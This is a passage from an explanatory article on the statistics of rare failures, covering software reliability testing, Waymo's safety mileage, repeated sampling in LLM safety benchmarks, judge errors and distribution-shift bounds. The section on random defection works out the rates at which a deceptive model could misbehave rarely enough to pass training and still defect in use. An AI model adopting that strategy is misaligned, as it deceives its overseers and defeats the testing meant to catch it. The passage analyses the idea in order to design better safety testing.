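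With a billion training examples, s = 20% and δ = 0, the guaranteed error rate is about 18.9%. With 100,000 examples, the third term alone is about 33%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem is therefore useful only for very large data sets, although the estimate behind it is useful for small ones.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would escape the bound, because it would never state a falsehood. But it would be a badly calibrated imitation of its training text, so δ would be large, and Kalai and colleagues show that the standard training objective pushes δ towards zero. Their bound therefore applies to base models, though later training can change this.

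The invoice assistant has a better chance on unseen cases than a model guessing birthdays, because what it learned from common currencies may carry over to a new one. Turning missing mass into a failure rate requires an estimate of how well the system generalises to unseen cases, which the Good-Turing estimate does not provide.

### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

Engineers working on aircraft control software faced the limits of clean test records long before language models. A common target in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers.

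In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could avoid the need for too much testing. They found that this was also true of reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs.

They also considered fault tolerance, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the versions check each other. Suppose the company used two assistants, each wrong on one invoice in 1,000, and paid only when they agreed. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one invoice in a million, and the developers could show this by testing each assistant separately. That would take about 3,000 clean runs each, or 6,000 in total, instead of 3 million. But if both assistants misread the same currency, they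 will fail together. To rule that out, the developers would have to measure how often both fail on the same invoice, which again takes about 3 million runs.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They pointed out that if a system has run for some time without failing, someone with no prior opinion about it should give it roughly an even chance of running for the same time again. Under Laplace's prior, the chance that 100,000 clean runs will be followed by another 100,000 is almost exactly 50%. Better odds require other evidence, such as the quality of the development process or the record of similar products, but they did not think such evidence was strong enough to establish the reliability required for aircraft. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise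 calls the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

Showing a modest level of reliability can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. This is compatible with the older results because the amount of testing needed depends on the target failure rate. If an emergency shutdown system is allowed to fail on one demand in 1,000, about 3,000 simulated demands without a failure are enough, and a laboratory can run that many. The developers of the invoice assistant could show a failure rate below one in 10,000 with less than a third of the test they ran. Engineers can't show that a system meets the aviation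 target unless they use methods that do more than count failures.

### Driverless cars after 271 million miles

Road deaths are a good test of the argument because people have been counting them for a long time. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles. A driverless fleet that drove this far without a death would show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the national average.

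At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Paddock, quoted in Fortune (2016). Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes even more driving. It requires about 96 deaths, because random variation in a count is roughly its square root, and at the human rate 96 deaths correspond to about 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of the 275 million. The total was just over 220 million at the end of March, according to Waymo (2026), and at the pace of those three months it would have passed 275 million in early July.

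The 275-million-mile figure applies only if nobody dies, but Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It reports fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injury. Its percentages imply that there were three such crashes in all, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. If none of the three was fatal, the upper bound is 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, almost exactly the American average for deaths in 2013. If one was fatal, the bound rises to about 1.7, and Waymo would have to reach 435 million miles without another to bring it back to that average. If all three were fatal, the bound is 2.9.

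So at best the fleet has only just reached RAND's threshold, ten years after the calculation, and a single death can move it a long way back. In August, CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported the death of a man in Dallas who was struck by another car and then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, so a death like this would normally count against it, but this one is not part of the 271.3 million miles, which end in June and do not include Dallas.

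The same mileage is more than enough to assess common kinds of crash. Waymo's figures imply about 183 crashes with a reported injury, against about 1,024 for human drivers. Even the count of three serious crashes is informative, because its 95% upper limit is about 7.8, far below 58. An independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). These results make a lower death rate plausible, since a car that avoids serious crashes should also avoid many fatal ones, but the count of deaths does not yet establish it.

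The national average is also a doubtful standard. It includes snow and country highways, while Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, a limitation Quartz (2026) says analysts have raised. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, warns against comparing low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones. Waymo tries to avoid this by using human crash rates from the areas where its cars drive. The choice of area makes a large difference, since Waymo's human benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix.

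### What the bound assumes

The rule of three holds only if the runs are independent. If wrong payments always come in batches of 50, as with the supplier that bills once a year, 100,000 invoices count as only 2,000 independent tests. The bound rises from 3 in 100,000 to 150 in 100,000, which allows 15,000 wrong payments in 10 million runs. Repeated tests may not be independent either. If the developers run 1,000 invoices 100 times each, they get 100,000 chances to see a random failure but only 1,000 chances to see one that depends on the invoice's contents.

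The test inputs must also come from the distribution the developers care about. Waymo's safety comparisons cover surface streets, so they are weak evidence about freeways. California has banned Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after a string of incidents, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*, and Waymo has suspended freeway driving everywhere. A test sample can stop being representative when developers reuse it, so the rule of three needs a fresh one. If they find a wrong payment, correct the assistant and run the same 100,000 invoices again, a clean result mostly shows that they fixed the errors they had already found.

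The system must also stay the same. Waymo combines miles from many versions of its software and hardware because each version has too few on its own. This is reasonable if each version is at least as safe as the last, but a new version's own record gives a much weaker bound. If a new version drove 50 million miles without a fatal crash, about what the fleet drives in three months, the upper bound would still be 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

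Finally, the bound assumes that every failure is noticed. If a checker catches each wrong payment with probability d, the bound becomes 3/(dn). A checker that catches half of them doubles the bound to 6 in 100,000, and one that catches 1% raises it to 3 in 1,000. If the checker is a second program that misreads krónur in the same way as the assistant, it will never catch this error, and the record can stay clean however many krónur invoices the developers test. Crash data have similar gaps. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. With only three serious crashes on record, one missing report could change the count by a third.

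## Repeated sampling without any change in distribution

Suppose that use differs from testing only in that the number of runs grows. Every run is still an independent draw from P, the assistant stays the same, and each run fails with the same probability p.

### How soon a rare failure appears

Since m runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^m, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^m

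If each run fails independently with a small probability p, the chance of at least one failure in m runs is very close to 1 − e^(−mp), so it depends almost entirely on mp, the expected number of failures. The chance reaches 50% after (ln 2)/p, or about 0.69/p, runs and 95% after about 3/p runs. The 95% figure is the rule of three, solved for the number of runs instead of the failure rate.

The chance of at least one failure from the krónur error passes 50% after about 693,000 runs and reaches 95% after about 3 million. If the company spreads its 10 million runs evenly over a year, it reaches those totals 25 and 109 days after release. The 100,000 test runs equal less than four days of use.

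The expected number of failures is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. After 1/p runs, the expected number is 1, but the chance of at least one failure is only about 63%, because some sets of runs contain two or more failures and others contain none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as equal in a footnote about a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. Such a model produces one harmful answer a day on average, but none on 37% of days.

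### A clean test followed by a failure

The outcome the developers most want to avoid is a clean test of n runs followed by at least one failure in m runs of use. Its probability is

(1 − p)^n · [1 − (1 − p)^m]

If p is large, the test catches the flaw. If p is tiny, the flaw probably never shows up in use either. The danger lies in between, and calculus gives the worst case. Writing q for 1 − p turns the expression into q^n − q^(n+m), which is largest when q^m = n/(n+m). Its value there is

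(n/(n+m))^(n/m) · m/(n+m)

This is an upper limit on the developers' risk, whatever p is. When use is as long as the test, the limit is 25%. When use is 100 times as long, as in the invoice example, the limit is 94.5%, and the risk reaches it when p is about one in 2.2 million. The krónur error, at one in a million, gives a risk of 90.5%. The risk is above 50% for any p between about one in 14 million and one in 144,000.

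The limit applies to the whole procedure of testing and then releasing only after a clean result, so it no longer holds once the developers have seen that result. If p is one in a million, the chance of a failure in use is still above 99.99%, even after a clean test.

A weaker limit holds even if the runs are not independent, as long as they are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their results is equally likely. Suppose there are n test runs and m runs in use, with exactly one failure among them. The failure is equally likely to be any of the n + m runs, so the chance that it falls in use is m/(n+m). If there are more failures, the test is clean only if all of them fall in use, which is less likely. The chance of a clean test followed by a failure in use is therefore at most m/(n+m).

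| Runs in use, compared with the test | Highest risk, independent runs | Highest risk, exchangeable runs |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth as many | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| One tenth as many | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Equally many | 25% | 50% |
| 10 times as many | 71.5% | 90.9% |
| 100 times as many | 94.5% | 99.0% |

The risk reaches the weaker limit if, for example, an archive of 10.1 million invoices contains a single invoice in krónur and somebody shuffles the archive before the test. The stronger limit still applies when p is unknown, provided the runs are independent for each possible value of p, because the average risk over those values cannot exceed the highest risk among them.

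### Failing at random on purpose

The same formulas apply to a system that deliberately misbehaves at random. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers a trained model that pursues a goal of its own and behaves well only because training would otherwise change that goal. Such a model would start to misbehave, or defect, once it knew that training was over. According to the paper, a model that could not tell whether training was over could still have a reason to gamble by defecting at random.

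In the paper's example, a model crosses a small grid five times. Its trainers want it to go to one corner, but its own objective is to reach another, and they can correct it only during the first two attempts. A model that can count the attempts goes to the trainers' corner twice and to its own corner three times, but one that can't count them does best by going to its own corner more than half the time. The trainers would probably catch a failure this frequent.

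Longer training makes the best rate of defection much lower. Suppose the same rules apply to 100,000 training runs followed by 10 million runs in use. A model that wants to defect as many times as possible should do so about once in 99,000 runs. It then has a 36% chance of getting through training without defecting, and if it does, it can expect to defect about 100 times in use. If the model needs only one defection in use, its best rate is one in 2.2 million, which gives it a 94.5% chance of getting through training without defecting and then defecting at least once in use. The Alignment Research Center describes this kind of system in its footnote on rare misbehaviour and cites the 2019 paper for a similar argument.

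The model wouldn't need to know precisely how long training or use would last, because any rate within a hundredfold range gives it better than even odds, but it would need to be able to randomise at such low rates. The paper offers this as a theoretical argument about what such a model would have reason to do, not as a report of observed behaviour.

The paper also mentions a model that looks for opportunities that would be exceptionally good outside training but are so rare that they probably won't come up in training. This would be a conditional failure, like the krónur error, so the same arithmetic applies if the opportunities are equally rare in training and in use.

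### What it costs to rule out random failures

In an online discussion with Hubinger, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that testers could deal with this problem by running the system in many separate test environments, each time for as long as it will later be in use, without searching for the inputs that cause failures. After k such tests, the risk of a later failure would be on the order of 1/k.

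The limits above give the same result. With k test periods, each as long as the period of use, the limit is 1/(k + 1) for exchangeable runs and about 0.37/k for independent runs when k is large. Kosoy proposed training and testing the system in synthetic environments, where mistakes do no harm, on the assumption that the real world comes from the same distribution as those environments. Hubinger agreed that testers could potentially handle random defection this way, but not defection set off by a trigger they cannot produce.

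To reduce its risk to 1%, the company would need about 37 test periods of 10 million runs each, or 370 million test runs. If it knew only that the runs were exchangeable, it would need 990 million runs. If a failure would be catastrophic, someone might demand a risk of one in a million, which would require about 368,000 test periods even with independent runs. For a system that will be used for a year, that means running one copy for 368,000 years or 368,000 copies for one year.

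Kosoy herself called the amount of work required prohibitive, but pointed out that it does not grow exponentially, since halving the risk doubles the work. Searching every possible input for a rare trigger would take far more work, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length.

Releasing the assistant gradually keeps the risk at each stage low but does not reduce the total risk. After 100,000 clean test runs, the company could release the assistant for 10,000 runs, with at most a 3.5% risk of a failure. If those runs were clean too, it could count them as part of the test and make the next stage slightly longer. Getting to 10 million runs in use would take 49 such stages, and the risk of a failure somewhere along the way could still be as high as 94.5%. The stages don't prevent the first wrong payment, but they help if the company can stop after it and avoid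 the next nine.

### Two models with the same failure rate

Whether a language model fails can depend both on which query it happens to receive and on which answer it happens to give. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually draws one at random, so the same query can produce different answers. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that a sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour.

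Consider two models that both fail in one run out of 1,000. In the first, every query has an elicitation probability of one in 1,000. In the second, one query in 1,000 always fails and the rest never do. Over 10 million varied queries, either model produces about 10,000 failures. How a tester sees them depends on the test:

| Test | Every query fails once in 1,000 tries | One query in 1,000 always fails |
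|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random queries, once each: chance of seeing a failure | 63% | 63% |
| One random query, 1,000 times: chance of seeing a failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Many queries, 1,000 times each: share that fail at least once | 63% | 0.1% |

Asking many different queries once each cannot distinguish the two models. Repeating a single query reveals the first model's failures but almost never the second's. If the tester picks a query that always fails, the first try reveals the failure and the other 999 add no information.

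Someone who wants a harmful answer from the first model has an even chance of getting it by repeating any harmful query about 700 times. With the second model, repeating a query doesn't help, and they have to find one of the queries that fail. Developers can train the second model on those queries, but the first has no particular queries to fix.

Real models fall in between. If query i has elicitation probability p_i, the expected share of queries that fail at least once in k tries is the mean of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over all queries, which grows with k. The average failure rate per try is the mean of the p_i, so asking each query more often makes the estimate more precise but does not raise or lower it on average.

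### What happens when researchers repeat the question

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four language models on about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark. An automated judge labeled each answer safe or unsafe. With three answers per prompt, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures. That is weak evidence of safety for any one prompt, since a prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 73% chance of producing three safe answers.

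Broadwater then collected 20 to 100 answers per prompt and reported that the estimated failure probability rose with the number of answers before levelling off. The share of prompts with at least one failure should rise like this, but the average failure rate should not, because the hundredth answer is no more likely to fail than the first. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, which uses the same method, reports average estimates already above zero with a single answer per prompt, as the formula predicts. Broadwater's study therefore gives good reason to think that sampling only a few answers per prompt misses many prompts that can fail, but not that it underestimates the overall failure rate.

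In a separate part of the experiment, with 100 answers per prompt from one model, the failure rate was 5.5% at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. Temperature controls how random the answers are. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so it should give nearly the same answer every time. So most of the 5.5% presumably comes from prompts that fail consistently, and repeating a prompt does little to uncover those failures.

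In a larger follow-up, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts to two models, collecting five answers per prompt in one experiment and 150 in another. The share of unsafe answers rose only from 7.50% to 7.54% for Qwen 2.5 7B and stayed at 0.63% for Gemma 3n E4B, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. The table compares those numbers with what the two extreme models would produce at the same average rate.

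| Prompts with at least one unsafe answer | Observed | If all prompts were equally risky | If some prompts always failed and the rest never did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 5 answers | 771 | about 1,840 | about 430 |
| Qwen, 150 answers | 1,554 | all 5,694 | about 430 |
| Gemma, 5 answers | 84 | about 180 | about 36 |
| Gemma, 150 answers | 290 | about 3,490 | about 36 |

Both models are between the extremes, and after 150 answers they are much closer to the one where a few prompts always fail. A small group of prompts causes most of the unsafe answers, and a larger group fails only occasionally.

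Testers can guess which prompts are on that longer list. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the five-answer results to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top 10% of the ranking contained 25.4% of the prompts that later failed for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with 10% expected from a random choice. For Qwen, picking prompts that resembled known failures worked almost as well. Such a ranking can save many runs, but it directs the search towards failures like those already found.

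The number of answers commonly recommended per prompt is far too small to detect rare failures reliably. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three for benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about deployment. Ten answers have a 95% chance of including a failure only if the model fails on that prompt at least 26% of the time. If it fails once in 1,000 tries, the chance is 1%.

Angell and colleagues sampled far more answers, 10,000 for each of 313 harmful queries. The queries come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse, and the researchers asked them directly, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. They first recorded one answer per query in greedy mode, which is equivalent to temperature 0, and then sampled the 10,000 answers at temperature 1.

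| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo, the safest of the five models, the number of queries with a harmful answer rose from one to 56. Repetition caused only part of this increase, because the researchers also switched from greedy decoding to random sampling. But the share of queries with a harmful answer kept growing as they sampled more answers at the same temperature, and repetition alone explains that growth.

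The models' safety ranking also depends on the number of samples per query. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen up to about 1,000 samples per query, and to more queries after that. Apparently, more queries get harmful answers fairly often from Qwen, while more get them very rarely from Llama. Llama would look safer on a benchmark with a few answers per query, but it may be the wrong choice for a service where people ask the same questions many thousands of times.

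If a query produces no harmful answers in 10,000 samples, its probability of eliciting one could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. Olmo gave no harmful answers on 82% of queries, but any one of those queries could still produce up to 3,000 harmful answers if people asked it 10 million times.

### When the judge makes the mistakes

Angell and colleagues used a language model as the judge because each model gave three million answers, too many for people to read. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability f, the chance of at least one false flag in k harmless answers is 1 − (1 − f)^k, the same formula as for the failures. With a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 and 10,000 answers per query, the judge would flag about 63% of queries whose answers were all harmless. A model that never gave a harmful answer would then get almost the same result as Qwen2.5-7B,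 which had 63.9%.

Such an error rate is easy to miss, because the judge would have only about a 3% chance of making any mistake on one answer to each of the 313 queries. Showing that its false-positive rate is below one in 100,000 would require checking its verdicts on 300,000 harmless answers and finding no false flags. Angell and colleagues list errors by the judge as a limitation but don't give a rate. They also propose a way to estimate elicitation probabilities that takes less compute. Its results largely match those from the 10,000 samples, but the match doesn't show that the judge is accurate, because both methods rely on it.

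A false-positive rate of one in 51,000 would be enough to produce Olmo's 17.9% without a single harmful answer, so the 17.9% alone is weak evidence that Olmo gives harmful answers. But it limits how much false flags can explain the other models' results, because the same judge scored all five models. Even if every flag on Olmo's answers was false, only 17.9% of the queries received one. To produce Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% by mistake, the judge would have to wrongly flag Llama's answers about seven times as often as Olmo's. That could happen if Llama's answers ramble more, but a large part of the difference seems more likely to be real.

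Correctly flagged answers can also be borderline. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 0.75 out of 1. One Llama answer that just reached this score gave general steps for making a fake ID and warned that doing so is illegal. Counting only detailed, usable instructions would give lower figures for the same answers.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice of judge matters. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, 100 times each, without changing the wording. One judging method counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a failure, and it found failures on all 50 requests. The other used a language model to judge the answers, including whether they were specific and convincing, and it found failures on only half of the requests. Both methods had found no failures when the researchers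 collected a single answer per request.

The phrase search could look quite accurate on single answers and still fail badly over 100, because one unusually worded refusal is enough to cause an error. If 5% of a model's refusals avoid the listed phrases, 100 refusals have a 99.4% chance of including at least one that the search counts as a failure.

The experiments on AIR-BENCH prompts are less vulnerable to false positives because they use fewer answers per prompt. With a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, the judge would flag only about 1% of harmless prompts after 100 answers, but with a rate of 1% it would flag 63%. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their judge with a human on 200 answers, and their figures imply that the judge flagged 17 of the 104 answers that the human considered safe. That sample must have contained many difficult cases, since the judge flagged just 0.63% of all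 of Gemma's answers. Even so, with a false-positive rate of about one in 2,900, the judge would flag 290 of the 5,694 prompts after 150 answers, so some of the additional prompts found for Gemma may not be real failures.

False positives distort the average failure rate much less. A false-positive rate of one in 2,900 adds at most 0.03 percentage points to it, however many answers the testers collect. Failures the judge misses are also less of a problem at large sample sizes. The judge in the same study caught 76% of the failures the human found, so if its misses are random, testers need only about a third more answers to find a rare failure.

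Testers can remove most false flags with little effort. If the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would produce about 313 false flags per model among the 3.13 million answers, few enough for people to read. Testers could also count a query only if the judge flags at least five of its 10,000 answers. This would reduce the share of harmless queries that count as failures from 63% to 0.4%, but it would also hide most queries that really fail only once in 10,000 tries.

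For rarer failures, most of the effort goes into reading the flagged answers. Discussing programs that detect catastrophic actions, the Alignment Research Center warns that if harmless actions trigger false alarms more often than a deceptive system slips up, testers can't tell the deceptive system from a benign one. If a checker wrongly flags one correct payment in 10,000, the company's 10 million runs would produce about 1,000 false alarms and 10 real errors, which an accountant could sort out in a few days. Bringing the risk of a later failure down to 1% would take 370 million test runs. The same checker would raise about 37,000 false alarms in those runs, and somebody would have to clear every one before the developers could call the record clean.

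## How much a shift can raise the probability of a rare event

Repeated sampling leaves the failure rate unchanged, but the Reykjavik office raised it a thousandfold. Developers who do not know about the krónur error cannot predict such an increase. They can still calculate an upper limit on it if they know how much more common any kind of input could become.

### A limit from the density ratio

The density ratio of an input x is r(x) = Q(x)/P(x), the number of times more probable x is in use than in training. Let A be any set of inputs, such as all the invoices that the assistant pays wrongly. If no input has a ratio above K, then

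Q(A) = Σ r(x) · P(x) ≤ K · Σ P(x) = K · P(A)

where both sums run over the inputs in A. For the Reykjavik office, K is 1,000 and P(A) is one in a million, so Q(A) is at most one in a thousand. The actual rate reaches this limit because every invoice that the assistant misreads has the highest ratio.

The limit also covers random failures if the chance of failing on any given input stays the same. It does not cover the new currency, which has probability zero under P, so no finite K applies to it.

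Developers can combine the limit with the rule of three. After 100,000 clean runs, P(A) is at most about 3 in 100,000, so with K = 1,000 the failure rate in use could be as high as 3%, or 300,000 wrong payments in 10 million runs. Lowering that 3% limit to one in a million would take 3 billion clean runs. Allowing for a K-fold shift multiplies the number of clean runs needed by K.

Choosing K is harder than using it because K, like the missing mass, depends on how the developers group the invoices. If they group them by currency, they might find that no currency has become more than 1,000 times as common. The limit based on currencies is wrong if the assistant's errors depend on the supplier and one supplier's invoices have become a million times as common.

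### Training for the worst reweighting

Developers who can settle on a K can also train for the worst shift it allows. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the highest average loss under any distribution in a chosen set, instead of the average loss under P. If the set contains every Q that makes no input more than K times as probable as it is under P, the worst Q covers only the 1/K of P with the highest losses. It makes those inputs K times as probable, which brings their total probability to 1, and gives all other inputs probability zero.

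The worst-case loss is therefore the average loss over the worst 1/K of runs. Financial analysts use the same quantity, the conditional value at risk (CVaR), to measure the risk of large losses. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) describes it as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of a given size. For a fraction α = 1/K and a loss L, *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives the formula, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, as

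CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/α }

As before, a wrong payment has a loss of 1, and a clumsy covering note, which occurs in one run out of 100, has a loss of 0.1. With K = 1,000, the best t is 0.1 and the result is 0.1 + 1,000 × 0.9/1,000,000 = 0.1009. The worst thousandth of runs includes the krónur invoices, but clumsy notes still account for 99% of the loss, so training for this worst case would mostly improve the covering notes. The krónur error makes up the whole worst case only when K reaches a million.

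*DORO* (2021) accordingly sets α to the share of the smallest group that matters, which here would be one in a million. But developers have to compute the worst case from their sample, and *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes CVaR there as the average loss on the fraction α of training points with the highest loss. A millionth of 100,000 invoices is a tenth of an invoice, so the most the developers can do is minimise the loss on the single worst invoice. That invoice is probably not in krónur and may just be mislabelled. Robust training therefore helps directly only with groups that are uncommon but present in the data.

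### Why a small overall distance is not enough

Developers often measure a shift by the distance between P and Q, which is easier to estimate than the largest ratio. But this distance can be small even when the shift makes a rare event far more common.

Suppose an event A has a probability of one in a billion under P. Replacing 1% of P with inputs that always trigger A, in the same proportions to each other as under P, raises the probability of A to about 1%, an increase by a factor of about 10 million. In 10 million runs, the expected number of failures rises from 0.01 to about 100,000. This shift is an example of Huber's contamination model. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains that in this model, a fixed fraction of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution.

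The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Here it is just under 1%, because 99% of Q is the same as P. Q(A) is therefore at most P(A) + 0.01. This is a useful limit if P(A) is 30%, but if P(A) is one in a billion, it allows Q(A) to be about ten million times as large.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken over inputs from Q. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. In this example it is

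KL(Q‖P) = 0.01 · ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 · ln 0.99 ≈ 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151 nats

KL divergence depends on how rare A is only through a logarithm, so making A much rarer to begin with adds little to it. The table shows the effect of using 1% of the inputs to trigger events of different rarity.

| Probability of A under P | Probability of A under Q | Increase | Total variation distance | KL divergence |
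|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 10 thousand times | 1% | 0.08 nats |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 10 million times | 1% | 0.15 nats |
| 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1% | 10¹⁶ times | 1% | 0.36 nats |

Reversing the direction gives an even less useful measure. KL(P‖Q) averages over inputs from P, which almost never trigger A, so it is only 0.01 nats in all three rows. The largest ratio K does limit how much a shift can raise the probability of a rare event. Its logarithm, sometimes called the max-divergence, is on the same scale as KL and is about 16 nats for the event in the middle row.

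The same difficulty affects a well-known result on domain adaptation, the problem of using a model on data from a different source. In *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, Ben-David and colleagues (2010) proved that a model's error rate in use is limited by

error under Q ≤ error under P + d/2 + λ

Here d measures how much P and Q differ for the kind of model in question, and d/2 is at most the total variation distance. λ is the lowest sum of errors under P and Q that any single model of that kind can achieve. It is zero if one such model can be right everywhere, but positive in a case like the two hospitals, where patients with the same scan need opposite answers.

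For a model with a 5% error rate, a distance of 1% and λ = 0, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 6%, which is useful. For the one-in-a-billion failure, it guarantees a rate of at most about 1%, and the example above reaches that figure. The theorem adds the distance to the old error rate, but a useful limit for rare failures would have to multiply the old rate instead. Measuring d more precisely would help only if the developers could show that d was close to one in a billion, which would take far more data than 100,000 invoices.

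### Reweighting past test results

Shimodaira's reweighting works for old test results as well as for training examples, if the developers know the individual ratios. They weight each test run by its density ratio and average the failures:

estimated failure rate under Q = (1/n) · Σ r(xᵢ) · failᵢ

where failᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise. This works because r(x) · P(x) = Q(x). Wu and Hilton use the same identity in the other direction for importance sampling, which deliberately draws inputs from a distribution where failures are common.

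Weighting cannot account for a failure that is missing from the sample. There is a 90.5% chance that the 100,000 test invoices include none in krónur. Every term in the sum is then zero, so the estimate is zero whatever the weights. If the sample has one krónur invoice, the estimate is 1,000/100,000, or 1%, which is ten times the true rate of one in a thousand. The estimate equals the true rate on average over many samples, but no single sample of this size can produce that rate.

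Statisticians often check the effective sample size, (Σr)²/Σr², which falls when a few runs have most of the weight. This check can also mislead, because it gives its best result when the sample contains no information about the problem. If the sample has no krónur invoice, every weight is 0.999 and the effective sample size is 100,000, the maximum. With one krónur invoice, it drops to about 9,300.

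The average weight is more informative. It should be close to 1, but without a krónur invoice it is 0.999. The missing 0.001 is the share of invoices in use that the test sample does not represent. If the developers assume that the assistant fails on all of them, they get a failure rate of one in a thousand, which happens to be right. But this requires exact ratios. Developers normally have to estimate the ratios from samples of P and Q, and the resulting average weight can easily be off by 0.001.

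### Where large ratios come from

Ordinary specialisation can raise the probability of a rare event by much more than a thousandfold. Suppose an accounting firm in Iceland adopts the assistant and uses it only for krónur invoices. These made up one in a million training inputs, but they are all the firm gives it. Each such invoice is now a million times as probable as in training, and the assistant fails on every run.

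If a customer uses a system only in a context that has probability c under P, the density ratio within that context is 1/c. For example, one company's product may use a general-purpose language model only to read insurance claims or to write code in an obscure programming language. The overall test record then provides little evidence about the failure rate in that product. If c is 1 in 100,000, a test of 100,000 runs would include only one relevant run on average.

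People who look for failures can raise the ratio further. Wu and Hilton give jailbreaks, prompts that get around a language model's safeguards, as an example of an adversarially chosen shift. An attacker who has found one can send it every time, so its density ratio for that attacker is one divided by its original probability. Their small models use a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so a specific string of 20 random tokens has a probability of less than one in 10⁹³. No realistic amount of random testing would produce that string, and a K large enough to cover it would be too large to be useful.

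When failures are triggered deliberately, the attacker's share of traffic is therefore a better guide to the failure rate than the density ratio. If one run in 1,000 comes from someone who reliably triggers a failure, the failure rate is at least one in 1,000, however rare the trigger was in training. For example, a supplier who noticed that the assistant paid 5,000 Icelandic krónur as if they were Danish kroner, about 20 times too much, would have a financial incentive to send more invoices in krónur.

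### When a system selects among its own outputs

A system can also shift the distribution of its outputs by choosing among them. In best-of-N sampling, a model produces N answers and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. P is now the distribution of single answers and Q the distribution of selected ones. The selected answer can only have some property A if at least one of the N answers has it, so

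Q(A) ≤ 1 − (1 − P(A))^N ≤ N · P(A)

If a bad outcome has a probability of one in a million per answer, selecting the best of 100 answers can raise that probability to at most about one in 10,000. Over 10 million selected answers, the expected number of bad outcomes would rise from 10 to at most about 1,000.

How much best-of-N sampling changes the probability of a bad answer depends on how the scorer ranks that answer. If no scores tie, an answer that scores higher than a fraction u of all answers becomes N · u^(N−1) times as probable. With N = 100, an answer at the very top becomes 100 times as probable, one at the 99th percentile 37 times, and one at the 95th percentile only 0.6 times. Best-of-100 sampling is therefore dangerous mainly if the scorer ranks a harmful answer above almost all others.

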